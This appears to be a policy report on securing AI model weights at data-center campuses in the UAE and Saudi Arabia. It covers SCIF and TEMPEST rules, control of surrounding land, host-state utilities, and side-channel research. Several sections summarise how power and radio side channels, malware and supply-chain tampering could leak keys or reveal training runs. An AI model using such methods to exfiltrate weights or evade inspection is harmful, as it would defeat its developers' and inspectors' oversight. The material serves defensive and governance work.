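- **Separation** keeps equipment that handles readable secrets, called red, away from equipment and cables that carry only encrypted or harmless data, called black. Otherwise a black cable could pick up a red signal and carry it out of the building.

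Distance can replace a lot of shielding. The planned UAE–US AI Campus covers 10 square miles. If the site were square, a server hall in the middle would be about 2.5 kilometers from the fence, a hundred times as far as an embassy room 25 meters from the street. In open air, a radio signal from the hall would be 10,000 times weaker at the fence than the same signal from the embassy room would be at the street. The distance helps only if nobody can bring a receiver inside the fence, and it weakens signals that travel along cables and pipes much less.

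Filtering and separation are harder in an AI hall than in an office. A power filter must pass ordinary electricity, so it does little to hide slow changes in the hall's power use, which also reflect the chips' work. The 1995 guidance recommended separations of a few centimeters to a few meters, which are easy to arrange between two desks. In a liquid-cooled rack, the coolant sensors and pump controls may be only centimeters from the processors, and they connect to a building management network that the operator would otherwise treat as black.

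Threat grades may soon matter less to these decisions. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes of the March 2026 meeting, industry representative Christopher Stolkey warned that the government's draft TEMPEST risk assessment tool tended to label every scenario "high risk". Contractors have an interest in avoiding expensive retrofits. But if the complaint is accurate and the government adopts the tool unchanged, a building in a low-threat country might need much the same shielding as one in a high-threat country.

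### A 200-megawatt phase as a SCIF

Suppose a US agency wanted the next 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus to meet the SCIF rules throughout. No law requires this for commercial work, but the example shows which rules a large data center could follow. For comparison, the two buildings that make up the first 200 megawatts were announced as finished in December 2026, about 19 months after the campus was unveiled in May 2025. Their proportional share of the $30 billion budget for the first gigawatt would be $6 billion.

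Assume that the new phase has 500,000 square feet of secure space and 2,000 construction workers at its peak. Both numbers are round guesses for illustration.

**Cost.** A SCIF costs an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. At those rates, the secure space would cost $175 million to $500 million, or about 3 to 8 percent of the $6 billion budget. The real cost could be considerably higher, because a data hall has far more power lines and cooling pipes to protect than an office does. Even twice the upper figure would be a sixth of the budget, a serious expense but probably not enough to stop the project.

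**Workforce.** The SCIF rule on general construction would stop the project as it is now organized. The developer, Khazna, is Emirati, and construction in the Emirates relies heavily on migrant workers. Under the rule, US firms would have to bring in about 2,000 Americans instead. This requirement is no easier in Category III than in Category I. The exception for military facilities would not apply, because the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base but not on it.

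The ODNI directive lets the head of an intelligence agency waive the uniform rules for a SCIF if there is a documented mission need. If the agency head allowed local labor, the project would still need people to watch the workers. With one technician for every 20 workers, 2,000 workers would require 100 Americans with top secret clearances and training in both surveillance and construction. Under the specification, the site's security manager sets the ratio of escorts to workers, so the actual number might be very different.

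In theory, surveillance would start earlier in Category I than in Category III. On a new campus, the difference might be small, because installing major utilities triggers surveillance in both categories and often comes early in construction. The requirements for finish work would differ more, since every American doing it would need a top secret clearance in Category I but only a secret clearance in Category III. Companies cannot obtain either clearance for purely commercial work, so the project would need a government sponsor.

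**Materials.** Random selection works best when the SCIF is a small part of a large building, but here the secure area would be the whole building. If the percentages apply to each delivery, a project that needs 20,000 wall panels would have to order 80,000 in Category I or about 57,000 in Category III, and find another use for the rest. Inspecting every panel would be more sensible.

Pumps, transformers and switchgear are much harder to inspect than panels. In either category, many would have to come from the United States by secure transport, which would add months but is feasible. The specification exempts rooftop equipment only if nothing from it penetrates the SCIF. Rooftop cooling units would probably not qualify, because their pipes must enter the building.

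**Schedule.** Accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes. That estimate comes from contractors in the United States, and the agency might need longer in the Gulf, where wallboard has to be shipped under guard. If accreditation began only when the buildings were finished, a 19-month project would take 31 to 37 months. An accrediting official can shorten the wait by granting interim approval after a successful inspection. The delay is expensive because a chip that was new when construction began could be a generation or two old when the hall opened.

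Converting the two finished buildings would be worse. When a SCIF expands into space that was not under secret-level control, the rules require "maximum demolition", which presumably means stripping the area back to its structure. A new SCIF in such a space also needs an inspection for listening devices, whatever its category, so Category III would lose one of its advantages.

### Why running servers do not fit the storage rules

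The storage rules are the part of the specification that fits AI least well. A server answering users' requests keeps the model weights in memory day and night, in readable form or close to it, because it uses them for every word it produces. The SCIF rules offer three main ways to store secrets in a permanent facility, and all three assume the secrets are on paper, drives or computers that people can put away.

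**Closed storage** means locking the material in approved containers, typically safes. A rack can't run inside a locked safe, so an active hall would fail this rule in every category.

**Continuous operation** is for rooms with staff on duty at all hours. This seems to suit a data center better, but the facility must still be able to store all its secrets in approved containers (or, in Category I, a vault). An operator could argue that switching off the power protects the secrets just as well, because memory soon loses its contents and only encrypted copies remain on the drives. Staff would then need to lock up only the keys. This argument might succeed, because the National Counterintelligence and Security Center lets accrediting officials accept unusual methods if they are verifiable and give at least equal protection. The argument would have to cover emergencies in which staff cannot reach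 the switches.

**Open storage** is the remaining option, and the threat rating matters for it. A Category III hall could use it if it had cleared Americans on the premises at all times, walls that resist forced entry for five minutes, and guards who respond to an alarm within five minutes. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Two posts in each of the two buildings would take 17 people, plus cover for illness and leave, which is a trivial payroll for a $6 billion project.

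In Category I, the agency head would also have to certify that the need was essential, and the material would have to be inside an approved vault. A concrete vault needs walls, a floor and a ceiling of reinforced concrete at least eight inches thick. An engineer could build a data hall that way, but it would need many openings for power, coolant and fiber, and each one would weaken the vault and give signals another way out. Under the specification, agencies should avoid open storage in Category I areas, a rule that would make little sense if they routinely approved vaults the size of a warehouse.

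A SCIF of this size would therefore be conceivable under a Category III rating if the agency got a waiver for the construction workforce. Under Category I, the agency would also need an exception for the storage, and that requirement would probably end the project.

### Protecting only a small enclave

A more practical option is to apply the rules to a small enclave, a separately protected room or building within the campus, and to use ordinary commercial security elsewhere. The enclave would hold encryption keys and perhaps some decrypted weights. Its size depends heavily on whether it holds weights as well as keys.

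An enclave for keys could be tiny, since Area Development notes that a SCIF can be as small as a shipping container. A 40-foot container has about 320 square feet of floor, which would cost $112,000 to $320,000 at the same average rates, excluding the key-storage equipment. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* that the Defense Department plans to produce about 50 mobile SCIFs, so suitable designs may become more common.

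Cleared workers could assemble the unit in the United States and send it to the Gulf by secure transport, which would avoid most of the problems with foreign labor and materials. The unit would still need accreditation. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims that their containers can be accredited without modification "may not be accurate".

Shielding and filtering the container would protect the keys, the secrets most exposed to a slow leak. However, servers outside the enclave must also decrypt the weights, and sending them the master key would undo most of the protection. The enclave could keep the master key and give each server a temporary key that expires quickly and works only for that server's copy of the weights. A spy who captured a temporary key would also need the matching encrypted copy. The weights would still be readable inside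 thousands of servers in the unprotected halls, where a dishonest technician might steal them faster than anyone could with a receiver.

An enclave that also held decrypted weights would solve this problem for the models inside it. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits in the processor memory of a single modern AI rack. But serving millions of users takes many copies, and every rack in the enclave needs power and cooling. A 1-megawatt enclave would have only half a percent of the phase's capacity. That might be enough for a government customer or for testing an unreleased model, while the rest of the campus ran models whose theft would matter less.

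The SL5 standard does not yet specify how to classify sensitive areas for TEMPEST purposes, and the classification is difficult for an enclave on a shared campus. The 2.5 kilometers to the outer fence would not count as inspectable space if the host state's technicians were working in the next hall with equipment that the American side could not examine. The boundary might then be the enclave's own wall, so the enclave would need heavy shielding on every side. The alternative is a legal right to search the neighboring halls and remove anything found there, which depends on who controls the land.

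## Who controls the land around a campus

An American company renting a server hall in Abu Dhabi could control access to the hall but have no say over the land outside. That land largely determines how much shielding the hall needs. It counts as inspectable space, which the NIST glossary also calls a "zone of control", only if interception from it is impractical or if someone has legal authority to find and remove an interception device there. Distance can make interception impractical, but only the host state can grant the legal authority, because nobody may lawfully search its territory without its consent.

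### Impractical interception and legal authority

The U.S. Air Force's 2001 manual has the most useful public explanation of the two conditions. It is old and concerns military bases, but the reasoning applies to any site. According to the manual, inspectable space is meant to mark the area where the risk of being caught would deter a spy service from trying. The reviewer considers whether a spy manager would risk losing a highly trained specialist and expensive equipment there. On a military base, the manager almost never would. Even exposed ground outside the base can count as inspectable space if a spy there would be too conspicuous.

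The result of this test depends on the adversary. An Iranian or Chinese specialist caught beside a Gulf campus would probably be arrested, which is a strong deterrent. An officer of the host state's intelligence service has much less to fear, because the police work for the same government. Interception by the host is therefore impractical only if the signal has become too weak to use.

The manual counts foreign ground as inspectable space if Americans have legal authority to identify or remove a device there "in concert with the host nation's security people". US personnel are considered to have access to an area if they can enter it with less than an hour's notice. An area that requires more notice is not inspectable space, presumably because a spy could use the time to pack up and leave. Under the current definition, the Americans would need authority both to identify a device and to remove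 it.

A joint search would work well against a third country's device, which the host also wants to find, but badly against the host's own, because the host's officers would be helping with the search and would know about it in advance. An agreement with Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could therefore extend the inspectable space on paper without reducing the danger from that government.

### What 10 square miles provides

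If the UAE–US AI Campus were a square, each side would be about 5.1 kilometers long, and a building would at best be 2.5 kilometers from the fence. Few buildings could be that far in, because only 5 percent of the site would be more than 2 kilometers from the fence and 37 percent would be more than 1 kilometer from it. A long, narrow rectangle of 2 by 13 kilometers would have the same area, but no point in it would be more than 1 kilometer from the fence.

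Even 1 kilometer is large compared with the distances in the Air Force manual. Its main table groups sites by whether their inspectable space is less than 20 meters, 20 to 100 meters, or more than 100 meters, and 92 percent of the square is in the last group. Signals from the table's leakiest class of equipment need 20 to 100 meters to fade. These figures describe the office equipment of the time, and a rack of AI servers uses far more power, so a CTTA would want new measurements. There is still a lot of margin, because in open air a signal is 625 times weaker at 2.5 kilometers than at 100 meters.

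That margin holds only against radio receivers outside the fence, and many people will have reason to be inside it. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects "large enterprises" and a science park on the campus, in addition to the cloud companies. Construction crews will presumably be there for years. G42 is to build the Stargate UAE cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to an Abu Dhabi government statement quoted in Varghese's *Stargate UAE*. The announcements do not identify the landowner or the guard force, or specify who may enter the ground between the buildings. The security commitments in the Commerce Department's announcement are about keeping technology from being diverted and checking who uses the computers.

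Suppose OpenAI has a hall at the center of the square, and another company has one 300 meters to the east that outsiders can enter only with a day's notice. OpenAI's guards could not search the neighboring hall in time, so only distance would protect OpenAI's hall on that side, though 300 meters would be enough by the 2001 standards. If the science park then opened a laboratory 60 meters to the west, OpenAI's hall would fall into the middle group and would probably need more protection. The manual requires a new review whenever the inspectable space changes size, so a campus built in phases could need one after almost every phase.

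### Leases, free zones, bases and embassies

The legal status of a site affects both the power to keep the host state's officials out and the separate power to go outside the site and search for a device. Only the second matters for inspectable space. The table compares the two powers for the main kinds of site, including the three types of "hub" in a draft Saudi law.

| Type of site | Who may search the surrounding ground | Who may refuse entry to host officials | What the status protects |
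|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial lease | Host police; the landholder's guards on its own land | Nobody, if the officials have legal grounds | The tenant's use of the leased space |
| Free zone | Host police; the zone's guards | Nobody, if the officials have legal grounds | Mainly ownership and business rights |
| Base used by US forces | US forces, host forces or both, depending on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Often land as well as buildings |
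| Diplomatic premises | Embassy guards inside the grounds; host police outside | The head of the mission | Buildings and their grounds |
| Saudi private hub (draft) | Presumably Saudi police, unless a treaty adds others | The foreign government, except in emergencies | Premises, staff, communications and data |
| Saudi extended hub (draft) | Presumably Saudi police, unless a treaty adds others | Unclear | Data, and possibly premises |
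| Saudi virtual hub (draft) | Saudi police | Nobody, as far as the draft indicates | Customers' data |

**A commercial lease** gives the tenant a right to use the space and turn away ordinary visitors, but not police who have a legal reason to enter. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that host governments may also have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies' laws do not always suit the United States.

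The US government has some control over American tenants. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) explains that a state can claim jurisdiction over its own nationals abroad, including companies, so it has a legal "hook" into foreign data centers that its companies operate. Congress could therefore order an American operator to keep its encryption keys away from local staff. But US agents need the host country's consent to search or arrest anyone on its soil, so the FBI could not search a van outside the fence without that consent.

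A careful tenant could negotiate much of what a CTTA would want, such as an empty strip around the hall, a ban on parking there, joint patrols, and access to neighboring plant rooms within an hour, but these promises might not hold in a dispute. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the company building the campus is hardly independent of the security services. That should help keep foreign spies away from the fence, but it would be awkward for a tenant who suspected the host of spying.

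**A free zone** is an area with special business rules. Zones in the UAE allow full foreign ownership, and the financial ones have their own civil and commercial courts. But UAE criminal law still applies in all of them. Moving a campus into one would therefore do little to enlarge its inspectable space, and the main benefit might be an extra fence and gate.

**A base used by US forces** is the most promising position, because the United States may control a lot of ground as well as the buildings. The host normally keeps sovereignty over the land. The agreement for that base sets the rules for entry and policing, often together with a status of forces agreement, a treaty on the legal position of one country's troops in another. The one-hour rule was written for this situation.

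Being near Al Dhafra Air Base gives the Abu Dhabi campus's operators no rights on the base and US troops no authority on the campus. At most, it might give the campus one well-guarded neighbor. Moving a commercial data hall onto land that US forces control would require the host country's agreement, and many base agreements limit the land to defense purposes.

**Diplomatic premises** have the strongest protection against entry. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, host officials need the consent of the head of the mission to enter, and the host must protect the premises from intruders. This protection covers the buildings and grounds but ends at the outer wall. The host's police control the street, and embassy guards have no right to search a car parked there. An embassy in a city can therefore have very little inspectable space.

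The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations covers property used for the purposes of a diplomatic mission, which do not include selling AI services to the public. A gigawatt campus therefore could not become diplomatic premises just by flying a flag. A small government enclave inside an existing embassy would be easier to justify.

### Saudi Arabia's proposed data embassies

A data embassy is a data center in one country that operates under the law of another. Reed Smith, a law firm, dates the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia uses it to keep backup copies of important government databases, a much smaller job than running AI models for millions of customers.

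Saudi Arabia's technology regulator, CST, proposed a broader scheme in its draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. The kingdom has not enacted it, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by another law firm, CMS. So no Saudi site can rely on the law's protections yet, but the draft is a good indication of what Riyadh might offer.

The private hub would have the strongest position. A foreign government would operate it for its own exclusive use, under a bilateral agreement with the kingdom. The draft law would give its premises, staff, communications, data and technology "appropriate immunities and privileges", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*. Saudi officials could enter only for critical threats, such as a fire or a national emergency, according to O'Connell's *KSA* (2025). Consulates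 have a similar exception, because a separate 1963 convention lets the host assume consent in a fire, but diplomatic missions have none.

A private hub could be a whole data center or a clearly marked part of one. If it is only part of one, the protected premises might end at an interior wall, with Saudi technicians working on the other side. None of the law firms' summaries mentions a right to search beyond the premises. However, the bilateral agreement would have to define the immunities, so the United States could ask for a buffer zone and quick access to it in the same negotiation.

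A private hub would not help a company like xAI, which sells its models to the public. xAI might be able to use an extended hub, where an approved operator hosts data under a foreign country's law. That would also require a bilateral agreement and a US government guarantee of the company's compliance, which the government might not want to give. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) found the draft unclear about whether extended hubs would have the same privileges as private ones.

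In a virtual hub, a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia would run the data center, and the law of the customer's home country would govern the customer's data. If xAI rented servers there, its model weights would probably count as customer data, and an American court could issue binding orders about them. That power might be valuable in a lawsuit, but it would not give anyone the right to inspect a neighboring building. The Saudi authorities could still act if they reasonably thought the hosting might harm the kingdom or another state.

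The Council of Ministers could cancel any of the three arrangements to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Pinsent Masons explain that the law would then continue to apply for at least 120 days so that customers could move their data. That is ample time to copy or erase model weights, but probably not to find another site for a gigawatt of computing capacity.

### The March 2026 strikes and the revised UAE plan

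On March 1, 2026, in the first days of the war, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Amazon reported that drones had "directly struck" two in the UAE and that one had landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings, cut off power and set off fire suppression systems, causing water damage, as Brookings reported. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Its cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

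Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. There is no public evidence that Iran obtained any data from the strikes, and destroying a server does not give the attacker a copy of its data. The strikes are therefore evidence of Iran's reach and intentions, but not of its ability to intercept emanations in Abu Dhabi.

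Leaked signals and drones also require different defenses. A 2.5-kilometer buffer can make a leaked signal too weak to use, but a drone flying at 180 kilometers per hour crosses it in 50 seconds.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map that claimed to show its location. By September, besides spreading the later phases across the country and building some of them underground, Emirati officials were considering other changes, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times:

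- putting the data centers with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains
- drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming equipment
- blast-resistant concrete, with extra backup power and cooling

Reuters could not determine how close the officials were to a final plan. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review".

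### How the new plan would change the buffer

Spreading the campus out makes it harder to destroy in one attack, but leaves each building with less land around it. The table shows the effect on the 4 gigawatts that follow the first phase, assuming square sites with the same land per gigawatt as the original plan.

| How the 4 gigawatts are divided | Distance from center to fence | Total length of fence |
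|---|---|---|
| One site | 2.3 km | 18 km |
| Four sites of 1 gigawatt | 1.1 km | 36 km |
| Twenty sites of 200 megawatts | 0.5 km | 81 km |
| Forty sites of 100 megawatts | 0.36 km | 115 km |

Dividing the land among four sites halves the distance to the fence and doubles the length of fence to patrol. Dispersal alone would still leave even the smallest sites in the table with more than the manual's 100-meter buffer. But the assumption about land is probably too generous. Nagraj reported that Khazna is about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, and a developer building on that scale does not need half a square kilometer of land. On a plot 100 meters across, the midpoint would be only 50 meters from the boundary, and a neighbor could be just on the other side.

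Each site would also need its own legal arrangements for searches and patrols. The mountain ranges are mainly in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, emirates with their own governments, so a good agreement with Abu Dhabi might not cover sites there.

Burial would do more to weaken radio signals. The Air Force manual lists a concrete floor poured on a steel pan at about 20 decibels of attenuation, which cuts a signal's power to a hundredth, the same as moving ten times farther away in open air. It lists an 8-inch reinforced concrete wall at only about 12 decibels, which cuts the power to about a sixteenth. Several meters of rock would usually block more than either, though the amount depends on the frequency and how wet the rock is.

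Blast-resistant concrete would provide some of this protection by accident. But builders designing for explosions may leave openings for air and cables that let radio signals through. They would need to consult a CTTA before pouring the concrete, because changing the openings afterward would be expensive.

Inspectable space is three-dimensional, so the operator of an underground hall would also need to know who controls the hillside above it and whether anyone else may tunnel near or beneath it. Burial forces all the power, cooling and data lines through a few shafts. These shafts would be easier to guard than lines scattered across a desert, but whoever controlled them would have access to every conductor leaving the hall.

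The air defenses could make the buffer worse. Interceptors and jammers need crews, vehicles and maintenance, and the crews would probably belong to the host's armed forces. If American guards needed more than an hour's notice to enter a missile battery inside the fence, the battery would not be inspectable space. Drone defenses often include sensitive radio receivers, so guards could no longer treat every unfamiliar antenna as suspicious. Noise from the jammers might hide some leaked signals, but only on the frequencies they used and only while they were on.

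A physical attack could also create an opportunity for interception. After a strike, firefighters, soldiers and repair crews would need to enter a damaged hall quickly, without waiting for an escort. Even the Saudi private hub, the best protected of the three, would have to admit them. An operator can prepare by setting the servers to erase their keys when they lose power, so that only encrypted weights remain. It can then search the hall for new devices before loading the keys again.

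## Power, water and telecommunications run by the host state

A server hall needs electricity, cooling and data links, and the lines that supply them extend beyond the site's fence. State-controlled companies provide most of these services in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Even a tenant whose hall is separated from the nearest road by 2.5 kilometers of desert could depend on a state company for the cable that crosses it.

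### Why a shielded hall still leaks

A metal enclosure keeps most radio signals inside, but any cable that passes through the wall can pick up stray signals from nearby equipment and carry them out. For systems too large to protect machine by machine, NSTISSC's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995) suggests shielding the whole facility and treating every power, signal and utility line that enters it.

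Power cables get filters, while metal pipes and air ducts usually get a nonconductive section at the boundary of the inspectable space. A plastic section does not stop a signal in the water, so MIRI proposes grounding both the pipe and the water to the enclosure wall. Building codes may prohibit nonconductive sections in some places, such as sprinkler pipes.

Grounding can also leak signals. Every rack must be connected to earth for safety, and filters divert unwanted signals into the same grounding system. NSTISSC warned that those signals can circulate through the building's ground wires and radiate from them.

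Power cables are the hardest to treat because the filter has to let the electricity through. Mains current alternates 50 times a second in the UAE and 60 times in Saudi Arabia. If a hall's demand rises and falls *f* times a second, its current in the UAE is roughly:

i(t) = I × [1 + m cos(2πft)] × cos(2π × 50t)

I is the strength of the steady current, and m is the size of the swing as a fraction of it. Multiplying this out gives the ordinary 50-hertz current plus two weaker currents, at 50 + f and 50 − f hertz. If the current swings once per second, these are at 51 and 49 hertz, and a filter that blocked them would in practice block the electricity too. Filters work much better at high frequencies, although MIRI found that commercial TEMPEST-grade models typically still pass some signals in the kilohertz range.

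NSTISSC's guidance exempts a power supply from filtering if the transformer is within the inspectable space and the average load is at least 100 kilovolt-amperes, or roughly 100 kilowatts. A 200-megawatt phase of an AI campus draws about 2,000 times as much. But the exemption presumably assumes that many unrelated machines on one transformer mask each other's signals, while thousands of AI chips may be working in step on a single job, so that their power swings add up. The campus might also fail the condition on the transformer's location, because a substation that only the utility's staff can enter is not inspectable space for the tenant.

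### What experiments have recovered

Much of the recent research on power draw is meant to help arms control inspectors tell whether a data center is secretly training a model, but a utility could learn the same thing from the same measurements.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a data center AI chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software could distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model's weights, which is quieter than the calculations around it. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, so a much slower instrument would have worked nearly as well.

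Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector to recognize permitted work on one H200 and flag everything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. But the method needs clean recordings of permitted work from the operator's own chip, which a spy would struggle to get. The test model also had only 168 million parameters.

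Power draw can also help identify a model. *Energon* (2025) reports that popular models produce distinct power traces on an Nvidia A40, which vary with features such as the number of layers. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack that identified model families and variants on both local and cloud GPUs.

Recovering the weights is much harder. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extracted weights from a two-layer network using a probe right next to a small Nvidia chip. It also detected radio leakage from a language model on a gaming GPU a meter away, through glass, but only as a proof of concept. Neither experiment took measurements from a power cable.

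Malware can make a power cable leak far more data than it would by accident. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) installed software that varied a computer's processor workload to send data through the building's wiring. The data rate was a hundred times lower at the building's main electrical panel than on the computer's own power line. At the panel, a 256-bit key would take 26 seconds to leak, and a 70-billion-parameter model would take almost 1,800 years.

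Two other studies come closer to what a utility could observe. In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the load on part of a supercomputer once a second and measured the mains voltage in a laboratory about a kilometer away, on the same substation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that records the power of an entire facility.

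| Study | Place of measurement | What the researchers detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply cable of one chip | Type of work | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Supply cable of one chip | Hidden training | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |
| Guri and colleagues | Power line of one computer; building's main panel | Data sent by malware | 1,000 bits per second; 10 bits per second |
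| Horvath and colleagues | Next to a small chip; 1 meter from a GPU | Weights; some leakage | Two-layer network; proof of concept |
| Alexakis and colleagues | Laboratory about 1 kilometer away | A deliberate once-a-second pattern | Voltage swing of 0.2 volts |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | Training in place of declared inference | At least 96% of five-minute windows, with 1% false alarms |

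The 0.2-volt swing is small, but the researchers controlled only a small share of the supercomputer, which also has batteries and flywheels to steady its power supply. The swing is the only result in the table that was actually measured outside the computer's building.

### From one chip to a hall of thousands

Some signals are easier to detect from a single chip, and others from a hall of thousands. In large-scale training, the chips all calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, typically repeating this cycle about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of a single busy chip by only about 0.4 percent. In a model of a whole data center by Alexakis and colleagues, power demand swung by 58 percent of its average with one large training job, and by 12 percent with many small jobs running at different rhythms.

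When 100,000 chips fluctuate independently and with equal strength, their fluctuations partly cancel. The total grows with the square root of the number of chips, so it is about 316 times the level of one chip. A rhythm that all the chips share grows 100,000-fold, so it stands out far more in the total than on a single chip.

A detail unique to one chip does not grow, and its power is about a 100,000th of that of the surrounding noise. With a bandwidth of 20 kilohertz, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a maximum rate of about 0.3 bits per second. A 256-bit key would take at least 15 minutes to leak, and in practice much longer.

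The equipment between the chips and the grid also lets slow signals through more easily than fast ones. NSTISSC considered a solid-state uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery backup that converts the current twice, a good barrier to leaked signals. That judgment is still reasonable for fast signals. With the values Alexakis and colleagues use for a UPS and the servers' own power supplies, a swing of 1,000 cycles per second shrinks to about 1/1,400 of its size, but a swing of one cycle per second passes almost unchanged.

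A utility could therefore plausibly detect that a campus is training a large model, and perhaps when a run starts, stops or fails. There is no public evidence that it could recover the weights from outside the fence. Detecting training also requires a fast enough meter. In the simulation, a meter that took at least two readings a second was enough, but one that averaged each reading over a full second caught only 32 percent of training runs. Ordinary billing meters are far slower, though grid companies also use faster instruments.

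Other periodic work can look like training, so a detection does not prove that training is taking place. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the amount of computing is harder to determine than its type, because total energy use only loosely limits how much computing is possible if the operator is hiding something. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a cautious upper limit from a power trace, which could be useful to an inspector but gives a spy only a rough idea of the campus's output.

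### Who supplies the Gulf campuses

Individual campuses may have their own contracts, but these are the main suppliers in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia.

| Service | Abu Dhabi | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | EWEC buys it from producers and TAQA delivers it; the emirate controls both | Saudi Electricity Company, in which the Public Investment Fund has a majority |
| Gas | ADNOC, which the emirate owns | Saudi Aramco, in which the state has a large majority |
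| Water | EWEC and TAQA | National Water Company, which the state owns |
| Fiber | e& and du, in which a federal fund has majorities | stc, in which the Public Investment Fund has a majority, and smaller rivals |

Foreign companies can invest in individual plants. In November 2026 TAQA, EWEC, Aljomaih Energy and Water Company and Sembcorp completed the financing for a $2.1 billion gas plant in Abu Dhabi, according to Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026). The AI campus would still depend on the two state companies, TAQA and EWEC, if it used the emirate's grid, though the plant is not specifically for the campus. In Saudi Arabia, the Public Investment Fund also backs Humain, so at some sites one fund could back the developer, the electricity company and the carrier.

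Since 1994, the United States has required its carriers to build in the ability to carry out lawful wiretaps, and many other countries have similar rules. A tenant should assume that both Gulf governments can order a carrier to copy traffic and keep the order secret. Where the state also controls the carrier, it might not need a formal order.

### What a supplier gains

The electricity company owns the meters and often the transformers, and the carrier owns the fiber and the cabinets where it joins other lines. A spy from a third country would have to hide an instrument near the campus, but a supplier already has instruments there for legitimate reasons. That also makes suppliers attractive targets for other countries, since a hacker who broke into a utility's metering network would not need to visit the Gulf.

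Transformers, valves and fiber joints need maintenance, which gives the host state a reason to send staff to the site, where a technician with a toolbox attracts little attention. The tenant's guards can check an identity card, but they may not know whether a replacement part is genuine. Equipment can also be tampered with before delivery. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that attackers could alter cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed. It describes data centers outside the West as especially vulnerable and says current AI hardware probably has little protection against leaked signals.

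*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the UAE campus, at full capacity, could use as much power as a quarter of current demand. A customer that large has to tell the grid company how much power it needs, when new halls will open and how fast demand might swing, or it could endanger the grid. Water use gives a rougher picture of the same activity. The host state can therefore learn a lot about the size and timing of an AI project without intercepting anything.

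### Fiber and encrypted links

Glass fiber carries light instead of electric current, so it cannot pick up stray electrical signals as copper cable does. However, many fiber cables contain a steel wire for strength, and NSTISSC's guidance treats these like metal cables if they carry unencrypted secrets. Cable without metal avoids that problem, but the converters at each end still contain electronics, which need shielding.

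Fiber can also act as a vibration sensor. MIRI notes that commercial instruments can detect vibrations along kilometers of fiber, so a cable touching a server rack could pick up sound from it. The sensor would still have to separate one machine's sound from the noise of the pumps and fans.

The more obvious danger is someone tapping the fiber and copying the traffic. Encryption protects the content if the tenant applies it before the traffic leaves the hall and the carrier does not have the keys. A wiretap order would then produce only encrypted data, unless the state could also compel the tenant to hand over the keys.

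The carrier would still see how much data moves, when and in which direction. Sending a one-terabyte model would fill a 100-gigabit-per-second link for 80 seconds. A burst of about that size to several campuses on one evening might reveal that a company was about to release a new model. Traffic from serving users rises and falls with the time of day, and MIRI estimates that it takes only a few gigabits per second for a large group of racks. Training across two campuses could instead produce heavy, regular exchanges between them.

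A tenant can hide these patterns by sending filler data so that the link always looks equally busy, though the carrier would still know where the link ends. The tenant needs enough capacity for its busiest moment. Sending filler costs little on a private fiber once the equipment is in place, but it could be expensive on a link billed by the gigabyte.

### Remedies and what they cost

Filters are the cheapest defense to start with. NSTISSC advised fitting them to individual machines or cabinets, because filtering an entire facility is expensive and usually less effective. MIRI estimates that the parts for a full set of defenses, including enclosures, jammers and sensors, would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computing cluster they protect, or less than $60 million for a $6 billion phase, before labor.

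MIRI proposes adding random noise to each power cable to mask the frequencies that filters let through. This could limit a hidden transmitter to tens of bits per second per cable. Filters and noise keep the host from reading most fast signals, regardless of who owns the cable outside the data center, but filters do not hide the slow, repeated changes in power draw during training.

**A substation under the tenant's control** would keep the utility's staff away from the hall and could bring the transformer into the inspectable space. Large industrial customers often have their own substations, so the extra cost might be modest. The American tenant would have to control it, because if Khazna did, access would pass from one company with ties to the Emirati state to another. The utility would still measure the high-voltage line at the fence, so it would keep much of its access, but farther from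 the hall.

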